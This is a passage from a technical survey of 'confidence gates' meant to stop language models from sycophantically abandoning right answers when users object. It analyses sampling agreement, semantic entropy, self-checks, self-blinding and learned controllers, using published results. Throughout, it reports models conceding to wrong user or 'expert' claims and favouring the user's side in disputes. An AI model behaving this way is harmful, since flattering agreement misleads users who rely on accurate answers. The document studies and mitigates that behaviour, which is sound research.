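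In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the name "situated faithfulness" to the goal of answering correctly whether the outside information is right or wrong. They compared fixed rules with self-guided reasoning, in which a prompt warns the model that the passage may be wrong and leaves the decision to the model. One of the rules is effectively a confidence gate, which keeps the model's own answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise adopts the passage's answer. They tested every question once with a right passage and once with a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy over both.

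| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the passage | 70.8% | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Add the passage to the prompt | 53.9% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 74.3% | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Compare the two token probabilities | 73.0% | 58.4% | 53.5% |
| Best self-guided prompt | 78.1% | 69.5% | 55.7% |

Ignoring the passage is equivalent to always keeping the answer. The threshold did better than ignoring the passage for all three models, by 3.5 points for GPT-4o and 11.3 for Llama. This is encouraging for confidence gates, although users, unlike passages, may insist or take offence.

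Comparing two probabilities did worse than checking one, even though the Bayesian rule needs both p(A) and p(B). The rule needs p(B) from before the model has seen the claim, but these methods measure it afterwards, when a high score may show only that the answer was easy to copy. The result therefore isn't evidence against a gate that records both probabilities before the user speaks.

The self-guided prompts beat every rule for the GPT-4o models but lost to the threshold for Llama. In one example, Llama was asked which city Richard J. Daley governed for 21 years. It correctly reasoned that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a passage that said Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak reasoning, and training Llama on its own examples of good and bad reasoning raised its score to 62.4%. All these models are now old, but if the pattern holds,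 fixed rules help small models most.

### Systems that respond to the user's message

Some systems ignore the model's confidence and look for signs of pressure in what the user writes. The system in *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) computes a risk score from four features of the conversation: how much the user seems to expect agreement, how uncritical the user is, how firmly the user holds a mistaken belief, and which persuasion tactic the user is trying, such as aggression or an appeal to authority. It detects these features by matching text patterns, and it raises the score slightly for long conversations. When the score is above 0.7, the system tells the model to put accuracy before agreeableness and restricts which kinds of background material the model may use. A second model call then checks the draft and can require up to two rewrites.

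Shah tested the system on 437 scenarios in which a user asserts a common misconception over three turns. A judge model counted sycophantic replies, including ones that corrected the user only after excessive validation.

| | No intervention | "Be truthful" prompt | Silicon Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |

On Claude, the plain instruction to be truthful achieved nearly all of the gain, and the full system prevented only three more sycophantic replies out of 437. On Gemini, the instruction did better than the full system. Shah explains that the risk score stayed at about 0.36 in the Gemini conversations, so the stricter mode never switched on. The system's improvement there must have come from its default prompt. The same may be largely true of Claude, since the stricter mode switched on in only 7 of 100 scenarios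 in a separate check from the same benchmark.

In Bayesian terms, a score like Shah's gives some evidence of how reliable the user is, but not of how plausible the two answers are. The formula assumes from the start that the user's belief is mistaken, even though an angry user can be right. Every user in the live test was wrong, so the test could not penalize the system for rejecting a valid correction.

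Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, train the model to choose whether to ask the user to clarify, align with the user, or counter the claim. This changes the model's weights, so it is not a confidence gate. The training reward increases with accuracy and decreases each time the model asks a clarifying question, disagrees needlessly, or endorses a misleading suggestion. Each penalty has its own coefficient, and a second trained component predicts suitable coefficients from the user's message.

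When the user was misleading, Llama-3-8B scored 44.8% on a cleaned-up version of MMLU. Prompting it to choose one of the three actions raised this to 51.9%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 53.8%. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, reached 61.4%, and the new policy reached 64.5%. The order was the same for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Most of the gain over prompting came with either kind of training, and the new policy added about three or four points.

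Asking a clarifying question is useful when the user objects without giving a reason, and the model's answer has become doubtful but no other answer is better. The question can bring out the user's reason, which is more informative than the objection alone. How often the model asks depends on the penalty assigned to each response. On prompts with false premises, Llama opened with a question 72% of the time when the penalties for asking and agreeing were both low. When Ranaldi and Pucci raised only the penalty for agreeing, it opened with a question 19% of the time and with a rebuttal 68%. Rebuttals were safe in these tests because the simulated user's misleading suggestions never contained the right answer.

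## Agreement among repeated samples

A gate that weighs the user's answer B against the model's answer A needs the probability the model gave each one before the user suggested B. Many commercial models return only text, but anyone can estimate these probabilities by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often each answer appears.

### From counts to a decision

When a user disputes an answer, the gate sends the original question to the model *k* more times, each in a fresh conversation that contains neither the first answer nor the challenge. The model must pick its words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, or all *k* answers would be the same.

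Suppose ten samples give A seven times, B twice and C once. The majority share is 70%. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, where *p* is each answer's share:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits

Entropy is 0 when every sample agrees and 2 bits when the samples split evenly among four options. The gate keeps A if A's majority share is high enough or the entropy is low enough. But if the disputed answer was C, the relevant share is C's 10%. Entropy doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is 1.16 bits whichever answer the model gave first.

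Entropy can also mislead when the user names an answer. The user in the table is the one from the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time on four-option questions. The model should therefore concede to B if B is more than 0.22 times as probable as A. Each answer's share of the samples is used as its probability.

| Ten samples | Share of A | Entropy | B relative to A | User says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
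| 7 A, 3 B | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.43 | Concede |
| 7 A, 2 B, 1 C | 70% | 1.16 bits | 0.29 | Concede |
| 7 A, 1 B, 1 C, 1 D | 70% | 1.36 bits | 0.14 | Keep A |

A gate based on the share of A treats all three disputes alike. A gate based on entropy most readily allows a concession in the last row, the only one where the model should keep A. The counts are already available, so the gate may as well use them.

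Counting how many samples agree comes from a method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer. This raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, and suggested using agreement as a measure of uncertainty.

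The share of samples that give a particular answer does not necessarily match the probability that the answer is correct. The share also depends on the sampling temperature, so a threshold chosen at one temperature may be wrong at another.

Agreement is also weak evidence unless the samples are independent. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about systems that check a model's provisional answer at several stages of one chain of reasoning. The checks share most of the same earlier reasoning, so if that reasoning is wrong, all of them are wrong. Asking for the answer ten times in one conversation would have a similar flaw.

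Leaving out the challenge also matters because a model that gave in every time would produce samples that agree perfectly. The sycophancy detector in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) measures agreement among samples drawn with the user's claim in the prompt. This can show whether the model wavers under pressure, but not whether it consistently gives in or consistently keeps its answer.

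### Sampling error and cost

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model would give an answer. If the true rate is 90%, all ten samples agree on that answer with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it is 80%, they still all agree 11% of the time. When the true rate is near the gate's threshold, the decision depends partly on chance. A gate set at 75% requires at least eight matching samples out of ten, so it keeps an answer with a true rate of 70% about 38% of the time.

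The probability of the user's answer is harder to estimate because that answer is often rare among the samples. If B has a true probability of 26%, ten samples will miss it about 5% of the time, so getting A ten times doesn't quite rule out a B probable enough to justify conceding to the user above. A hundred samples would miss an answer with a probability of 3% about as often. If all hundred are A, and the sample shares can be trusted, the model should keep A even against a user who is right 90% of the time.

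Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples because the accuracy of the majority vote soon levels off. A rule that uses agreement to decide whether the model concedes may need more, since finding the most common answer is easier than measuring its share.

Each sample requires a full model call, including any reasoning. A gate can reduce the number of calls by sampling only after a user objects, and it can run them in parallel so that the user waits about as long as for one. It can also stop sampling early. If the rule is to keep an answer when at least seven of ten samples agree with it, the gate can stop as soon as seven agree or four differ. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) describes published methods of this kind. Some stop once the samples agree enough, and others vary the number of samples by question.

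### Free-text answers

Counting matching answers is simple when they are letters or numbers. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and a gate that counted them separately would underestimate the model's confidence. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups.

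Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, using a second language model to check. The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, as in the example above. It did about as well and works with models that return only text.

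With ten samples per question, semantic entropy told right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. Entropy that ignored meaning reached 0.69. The models are old, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. Lee's best gates had a similar AUROC, 0.81, but hardly raised accuracy.

Grouping answers also introduces errors. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two versions of this grouping with a human's grouping and found agreement of 0.61 to 0.89 on several measures, where 1 is perfect. A gate that splits answers too finely will allow too many concessions.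 The gate also has to decide which group, if any, the user's answer belongs to.

Comparing answers requires more computation. The method checks each new answer against one member of every existing group, in both directions. That takes 18 checks for ten answers that all agree and 90 for ten that all differ.

### What MUSE measured

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether disagreement among samples predicts concessions. Their framework, MUSE, used 3,185 multiple-choice questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They sampled six open models (24 to 70 billion parameters) 100 times per question at a temperature of 1. To save money, they sampled GPT-5.4 50 times each on 300 questions from each set.

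Each question originally had ten options. For the conversation, Guo and colleagues cut these to the right answer and three random wrong ones, and the model chose one. In the next message, they suggested a new wrong option and asked the model to choose between it and its first answer. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often they switched.

| Questions | Seven-model average, samples unanimous | Seven-model average, samples split | GPT-5.4, unanimous | GPT-5.4, split |
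|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models generally conceded more often when their samples disagreed, but the size of the effect varied greatly. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B conceded 7.0% of the time when its samples were unanimous and 77.2% when they were not. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B conceded 4.9% of the time when its samples were unanimous and 4.6% when they were not. Some of the rates for split samples are based on few questions. For example, GPT-5.4's samples disagreed on only about a tenth of the economics questions, so its 21.9% concession rate for split samples is based on roughly 30 questions.

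Concessions after unanimous samples matter more for a gate that protects only unanimous answers, because those are the ones it would block. The published rates imply that they made up about 70% of GPT-5.4's concessions on economics and 40% on business, with the two medical sets in between.

MUSE can't show whether such a gate would raise accuracy. The user always suggested a wrong option, so conceding never corrected an answer, and a gate that blocked every concession would look perfect. The concession rates also include switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. A fairer test would have the user suggest the right answer in some conversations and record how often the model's samples had all agreed on a wrong answer.

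Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model concedes after giving the same answer in every sample, and they attribute it to later training that rewards models for pleasing people. Their experiment doesn't establish this cause because, as they acknowledge, it didn't compare the models with versions without that training.

### Plausible suggestions and expert users

Guo and colleagues also varied how plausible the suggested option was. In one version they suggested the wrong option the model had chosen most often in the samples, and in another the one it had chosen least often. Models conceded more to the popular wrong option, whether they were uncertain or appeared certain. When the samples were unanimous, random suggestions had about the same effect as unpopular ones, probably because models rarely choose more than a few of the ten options.

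Plausibility affected even unanimous answers, which makes it unclear what "unanimous" means here. If all 100 samples had chosen A from the full list of ten options, no wrong option could have been chosen more often than another. The entropy in this test therefore probably covers only the four options that the model saw first, although the paper elsewhere describes it as covering all ten. If so, a model could have chosen A every time because the strongest alternative wasn't among those four. When the user then suggested that alternative, the model had some reason to reconsider, so its concession wouldn't be pure sycophancy.

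A gate for multiple-choice questions could fail in the same way if the user proposes an answer that isn't among the options. Sampling free-text answers would avoid this, since the samples can then include any answer the model is reasonably likely to produce.

The other variation changed who seemed to be speaking. The neutral message presented an alternative for the model to consider, the assertive one presented the alternative as what the user believed was correct, and the authoritative one attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally conceded more when the speaker seemed more expert. On economics, the expert wording made Mistral and Qwen more likely to concede even when they were certain, but it affected GPT-5.4 mainly when the model was uncertain. Olmo showed both effects.

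Some deference to experts is sensible, because a model should concede more readily to a more reliable user and cannot know that the experts in an experiment are always wrong. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to what Bayes' rule implies, because a claim of expertise should matter most when the model has doubts.

### Errors that every sample repeats

A model can be wrong in the same way every time, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. More sampling won't reveal such a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch it.

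Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats when sampled again. They took wrong answers from several open models on trivia and science questions, drew 15 more samples for each, and classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested how well semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples, separated right answers from each kind of error. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse, for self-consistent errors.

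This second result is close to inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, while the samples for right answers sometimes vary. How common such errors are matters more. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a greater share of them are invisible to a gate that relies on agreement. (Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than the temperature of 1 in MUSE, so some of these errors might vary at a higher setting.)

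If a model keeps its answer whenever repeated samples all agree, it will also keep every wrong answer that it gives consistently, even when a user objects. The users who object may be the ones most worth hearing, since a user who shares the misconception has no reason to object.

The break-even rule gives the share of corrections that a gate can block before it lowers accuracy. Suppose that a gate protecting only unanimous answers blocked 60% of Qwen3-4B's wrongful concessions on MMLU. Without a gate, the model made 1.64 corrections for each wrongful concession, so the gate would lower accuracy if it also blocked more than about 37% of the corrections. It would block a correction whenever the model's original wrong answer was unanimous, but neither MUSE nor Tan and colleagues measured how many of the corrected errors were unanimous.

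A second model could help catch self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A gate could sample both models and protect an answer only if they agree, but this would take roughly twice the compute. Tan and colleagues preferred a trained classifier, which takes less compute and uses the second model's internal activity as it processes the answer. They tested it for detecting errors, not for deciding whether to concede.

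### Gates in debates between models

No published experiment appears to have used agreement among samples to decide whether a model may concede to a user. Lee's gates come closest, but they relied on other estimates of confidence. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested a different use of sampling. It chose one of 16 replies by the model's reported confidence, which barely reduced sycophancy.

Research on debates between models comes closer to using confidence as a gate, although most of the methods use it to decide whether to hold a debate, not whether to accept the outcome. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), one model answers first, and the others join in only if its confidence is at or below a threshold. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including some that tell each model how confident the others are.

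*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate to each other. One model makes a first prediction, two others may debate it, and a judge decides. Debating every case did not help and could lower performance. When the first model was unsure, debate corrected far more errors than it introduced. When the first model was confident, it was usually right, and a debater could mislead the judge with a plausible case for the wrong answer. The system therefore held debates on only the 14% of cases where the first model was least certain.

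This supports the general idea of a confidence gate, but a debate among models is a poor substitute for a dispute with a user. Skipping the debate loses little because the debaters have only the input that the first model already had, but a user may know something that the model never learned.

Confidence doesn't always predict which models will change their answers in a debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured models' confidence before they debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On one of the paper's two confidence scores, models that later kept their answers averaged 88.6 out of 100, while those that adopted another model's answer without seeing its reasoning averaged 85.8. Scores within each group varied by about 20 points, so a threshold between the two averages would have separated the two groups poorly.

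## Checking the answer again before replying

Counting samples cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. A gate can instead have the model check its answer, for example by reasoning for longer or going back over its steps. The gate keeps the answer if the check confirms it, and lets the model concede if the check finds a mistake or produces a different answer.

### What the model sees during the check

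| Check | First answer in view? | User's objection in view? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering under challenge | Yes | Yes | Replies to the user and settles on an answer |
| Neutral re-ask | Yes | No | Answers again after a message such as "Please think again carefully" |
| Fresh solution | No | No | Solves the question in a new conversation |
| Step check | Yes, with its reasoning | Not necessarily | Tests separate facts or steps |

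A model without a gate already reconsiders its answer when challenged. The other checks need an extra model call that the user doesn't see.

Asking the question again in neutral terms hides the user's objection, but the request to think again may itself suggest that something is wrong. Leaving the first answer visible has the opposite effect, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models hold on to an answer they can see. Solving the question from scratch avoids both influences, but it leaves out any evidence the user offered. It may also add little, because the model gave its first answer before the user objected, and solving again under the same conditions only produces another sample. To be a real check, a fresh solution needs more room to reason or different instructions.

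### A claim left in view

Staying in the same conversation and telling the model to ignore the objection would take less compute. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Their questions had no answer key, and sixty were personal disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. In each prompt, they gave both sides of the story, labeled one as the user's, and asked the model to choose.

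Swapping the labels shifted the models' preference towards the user by an average of 9.3 logits for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen. (A logit is a unit of log odds, and each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Qwen still favored the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction tested. Most of the instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias without removing it, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favored the other party instead, by 5.9 logits.

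They also gave the models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including these facts changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.9 logits. Asking it to decide as if it didn't know them increased the gap to 9.2 logits. The gap was still 7.3 when they added a version of the case without these facts to the same conversation and asked the model to consider only that version. Telling a model to "forget what the user said and solve it again" is therefore probably a poor substitute for starting a new conversation, though the effect may be smaller for factual questions.

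Self-blinding, in which the model consults a fresh copy of itself that has not seen the biasing text, works better. For the disputes, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed the model its copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 79% of the time, and its bias shrank but did not disappear. It accepted 83% of verdicts that favored the user and 76% of those that didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%, although its reported overall rate of 85% can't be right because it is lower than both.

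Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as intentional sycophancy. The model might instead have weighed the copy's verdict against its own biased judgment, which requires no intention. Either way, a gate should apply a fixed rule to the copy's answer rather than leave the final decision to a model that has read the objection. The gate should also write the copy's prompt. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy about a dispute, they rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

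If the user offers evidence, the gate could pass it to the copy without revealing who supplied it. Christian and Mazor didn't test this.

### Room to reason

How much the model may write during the check also matters. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions at two reply limits.

| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Right answers wrongly conceded | 8.4% | 13.6% |
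| Change in accuracy (95% interval) | −1.3 points (−3.3 to +0.6) | +5.7 points (+2.9 to +8.5) |

The longer limit produced about 105 more corrections and 35 more wrongful concessions. It raised Qwen3-8B's correction rate from 21.8% to 43.1% and left its rate of wrongful concessions at about 13%. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B's correction rate rose from 21.3% to 49.6%, while its rate of wrongful concessions stayed at 3.6%.

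Qwen3-4B's median reply was 396 tokens long, and only 6% of its replies reached the 1,024-token limit. The model gave up 38.7% of its right answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in complete replies. Hard questions probably make replies longer and answers less certain, so this difference doesn't prove that cutting a reply short causes a concession. The table is better evidence because it compares the same questions.

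Lee also looked for a signal in the models' internal activity that distinguished wrong answers they would correct from wrong answers they would keep. When replies were short, the same signal helped predict which right answers the models would give up, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69. With full replies, it was close to chance, at 0.41 to 0.60. This suggests that a model with little room to reason has a tendency to change its answer whether or not the answer is right.

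Lee concludes that short replies hide a model's ability to correct itself. However, Lee read the models' first answers from the probabilities of the four option letters straight after the question. The models gave those answers without reasoning, so the reply to the challenge was their first chance to work the problem out. Qwen3-4B might have corrected as many errors if the user had simply asked it to show its working.

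*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of self-correction methods, gives some support to this explanation. In its tests, the methods could improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning was competitive with them. Models already built to reason gained little from further correction.

Lee didn't have the model solve the problem again, in up to 1,024 tokens, without seeing an objection. That test would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the challenge. If reasoning accounts for most of the corrections, a gate could get many of them from a private check and avoid some of the wrongful concessions.

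### Errors that survive a second attempt

Tran's results in *Not One Belief* look much less promising. Qwen2.5-7B's 81 wrong trivia answers were still wrong after Tran asked it to answer again. Tran then tried several ways to fix these errors.

| Next step | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| Keep asking again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Keep asking again, up to the tenth turn | 3 of 81 |
| Ask the question in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
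| Let the model abstain if it is not confident | 0 of 81 |
| Supply the right answer | 75–95%, depending on the wording |

Asking again, starting a new chat and giving the model the option to abstain each fixed at most 5% of such errors in four further sets. These sets contained 61 to 230 errors each, and one came from the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

One likely reason for the contrast with Lee is that trivia depends on recall. A model can redo a calculation, but more thought seldom recovers a fact it never learned. The type of question doesn't fully explain the contrast, because Tran also used grade-school maths problems, again with short answers, and asking again fixed only 14 of 188 errors. A model can hardly redo a calculation if it may write only a short phrase. Tran tested no prompt that asked for reasoning, so step-by-step work might still fix persistent errors. When asking again, Tran also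 told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged corrections.

Lee's questions also had four options each. A model that abandons a wrong option and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, whereas a random change to a free-text answer will almost never be right. Random switching could explain the 12.3% correction rate with short replies, but not the 43.2% rate with full replies, because switching every wrong answer at random would correct only about 33%.

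The test uses only errors that remained after one re-ask. This didn't make the test unfairly hard for the 81 errors in the table, because the first re-ask corrected none of Qwen's wrong answers, so the selection excluded no errors.

The new chat's failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Under Tran's default setting, the model picks the most likely token at each step, so asking the same question in a new chat should produce nearly the same answer. Solving the problem again with random sampling or longer reasoning could do better.

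Letting the model abstain corrected no wrong answers but produced a usable confidence signal. Qwen abstained on 94% of its persistent errors and on 62% of the 114 answers that were right both times. A gate that protected an answer only when the model declined to abstain would have protected about 43 right answers and five wrong ones. About 90% of the protected answers would have been right, but most of the right answers would have gone unprotected.

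### Persistence as a measure of confidence

Asking the model again in neutral terms can also measure its confidence. If the model gives the same answer after being told to think again, the gate treats the model as confident. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on three models from 2024. The table shows their results on 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, after the prompt "Please think again carefully".

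| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Second answers right | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| Right answers kept | 87% | 49% | 20% |
| Wrong answers kept | 77% | 14% | 0% |

All three models kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so persistence is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is a weak signal for a gate to use alone. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.60 for Mistral. GPT-4o's gate would block most corrections, and Mistral's would leave 80% of right answers unprotected.

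The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model keeps its answers. Mistral kept 13% of its answers when Pawitan and Holmes simply asked it to think again, but 98% when they first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always have the model double-check its answers. The share rose from 39% to 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 83% to 98% for GPT-4o. A designer who measures persistence would have to test each prompt on each model, and probably again after every update.

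GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral also changed their answers much less often when they had first worked through a structured reasoning plan. This fits the idea that a model easily abandons answers it gave without working them out.

Pawitan and Holmes warn that trying this informally can mislead. When asked to think again on a set of logic questions, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its errors but also changed 83% of its right answers. A teacher who said "think again" only after wrong answers would see only the corrections, so the model would look excellent.

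### Putting the gate into a prompt

A designer can also describe the gate in the prompt. Li (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, proposed the If-or-Else prompt, which asks the model to assess its confidence, keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise revise it. The proposal was part of a debate about whether models can improve their answers without outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) had found that they rarely do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tried to explain such failures in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*.

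*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that self-correction works if the sampling temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong. Zero temperature is not enough, because Pawitan and Holmes used it and two of their three models lost accuracy. The advice about prompts has more support, since models kept more of their answers when the request to reconsider sounded routine.

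*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* tested more recent models, with mixed results, on two maths benchmarks and one of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged and lowered GPT-5's. No user disputed the answers, so the drop came from reconsidering alone.

A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero. Unguided self-correction had lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, a loss larger than 2 points presumably because it built up over several rounds. With the prompt, the model scored only 0.2 points higher than it would have by keeping every first answer.

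Lee tried a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, then challenged its answers directly. With 96-token replies, wrongful concessions fell from 7.9% to 7.3% and corrections rose from 13.4% to 14.2%, which Lee counts as no measurable effect. All these prompts are limited because nothing enforces the rule. The model has to assess its own confidence, often with the objection already in its context, and may then fail to act on that assessment.

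### A learned controller

In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) use a small separate neural network, rather than a prompt, to decide when a model should stop revising its work on a maths problem. Their system, CoRefine, doesn't change the model's own weights.

CoRefine first calculates a confidence score for every token the model wrote:

*C* = −(1/20) Σ log *P*(*j*)

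The sum covers the 20 most likely tokens at that position. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have very low log-probabilities. CoRefine averages the scores within 16 consecutive segments of the reasoning, and the controller uses these 16 numbers to choose one of three actions:

- **Halt:** return the current answer.
- **Rethink:** show the model the last part of its reasoning and ask it to look for weak points, calculation errors and gaps in logic.
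- **Alternative:** ask the model to try a completely different method.

Rethinking is a form of step check. Jin and colleagues trained the controller on past attempts with known outcomes. It learned to stop when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong and the past attempts included an action that later led to a right one, it learned to choose that action.

On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, CoRefine raised an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 77.4% on a single attempt to 86.7%. A majority vote over 20 samples scored the same but used more than four times as many tokens. On another contest, the vote scored 91.3% and CoRefine 86.7%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The results may also overstate how well CoRefine's controller works on new problems. Jin and colleagues say they reserved 70%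 of the problems for evaluation, but some results cover all 30 problems in each contest, which would include those used for training.

### Why not use a threshold?

Jin and colleagues chose a learned controller partly because confidence behaved differently at different stages of the reasoning. Wrong attempts began with slightly higher confidence than right ones and ended with lower. In right attempts, DeepSeek's confidence rose towards the end, while Qwen3-32B's fell throughout. An average over the whole attempt hides these patterns, and a threshold set for one model may not suit another. A threshold chosen for first answers would also be too high for later ones, because confidence dropped sharply when a model revised its work, from an average score of 15.7 on the first attempt to 12.9 on the second and 8 or 9 after that.

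Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 205 multiple-choice biology questions. When they added "Insufficient information" as an option, the model's accuracy fell from 38.5% to 3.4%. Discarding low-confidence attempts made the results worse, because the model was more confident when it refused than when it answered correctly. A version of CoRefine with a fourth action, accepting the refusal, raised accuracy to 16.3%.

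That is still below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of the gain probably came from the follow-up prompts, which removed the refusal option and required an answer. The training data also appears to come from the same 205 questions.

Another of their experiments is more favorable to thresholds. They built a controller from eight fixed rules that combined confidence thresholds with the number of attempts and whether the answer had changed. For example, it halted when confidence was above 0.85 and the answer had stayed the same. Replacing these rules with a neural controller raised accuracy on one of four contests, from 83.7% to 86.3%, and made no difference on the other three. A single threshold on average confidence may be too crude, but these rules did nearly as well as a trained network.

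Jin and colleagues did not test CoRefine on disputes with users, but a gate could run its controller on the reasoning behind the first answer as soon as a user objected. If the controller halted, the model would keep its answer. Otherwise, it would rethink. In validation, DeepSeek's controller halted on 96.5% of right answers and about 37% of wrong ones, while Qwen3-32B's halted on 85% and about 15%. These figures suggest that Qwen3-32B's controller would protect fewer right answers but leave more errors open to correction.

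## Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

Repeated sampling and second attempts both make the model answer the question again. A gate can avoid most of that computation by using a confidence score taken from the first answer or from the model's reply to one short question about it. Researchers have used such scores to tell right answers from wrong ones, predict which answers a model will give up, and test whether a model acts on its own confidence. A score that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

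### Five signals

| Signal | How to obtain it | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Read the probability of the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question | Token probabilities |
| Length-normalized likelihood | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, then undo the logarithm | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number or a phrase such as "highly likely" | Text only |
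| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" | Token probabilities and a short extra call |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right | Internal activity, and training answers with known results |

Lee obtains the option probability by starting the model's reply with "The answer is (" and reading the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Such probabilities are often too extreme. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) corrects them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Sampling temperature works the same way, but here the scaling changes only the reported confidence, not the answer. For GPT-4o the best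 constant was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 98% into 72% if there were two options.

Free-text answers have no option letters, so the usual choice there is length-normalized likelihood. For an answer of *n* tokens, where the model gave token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ:

likelihood = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

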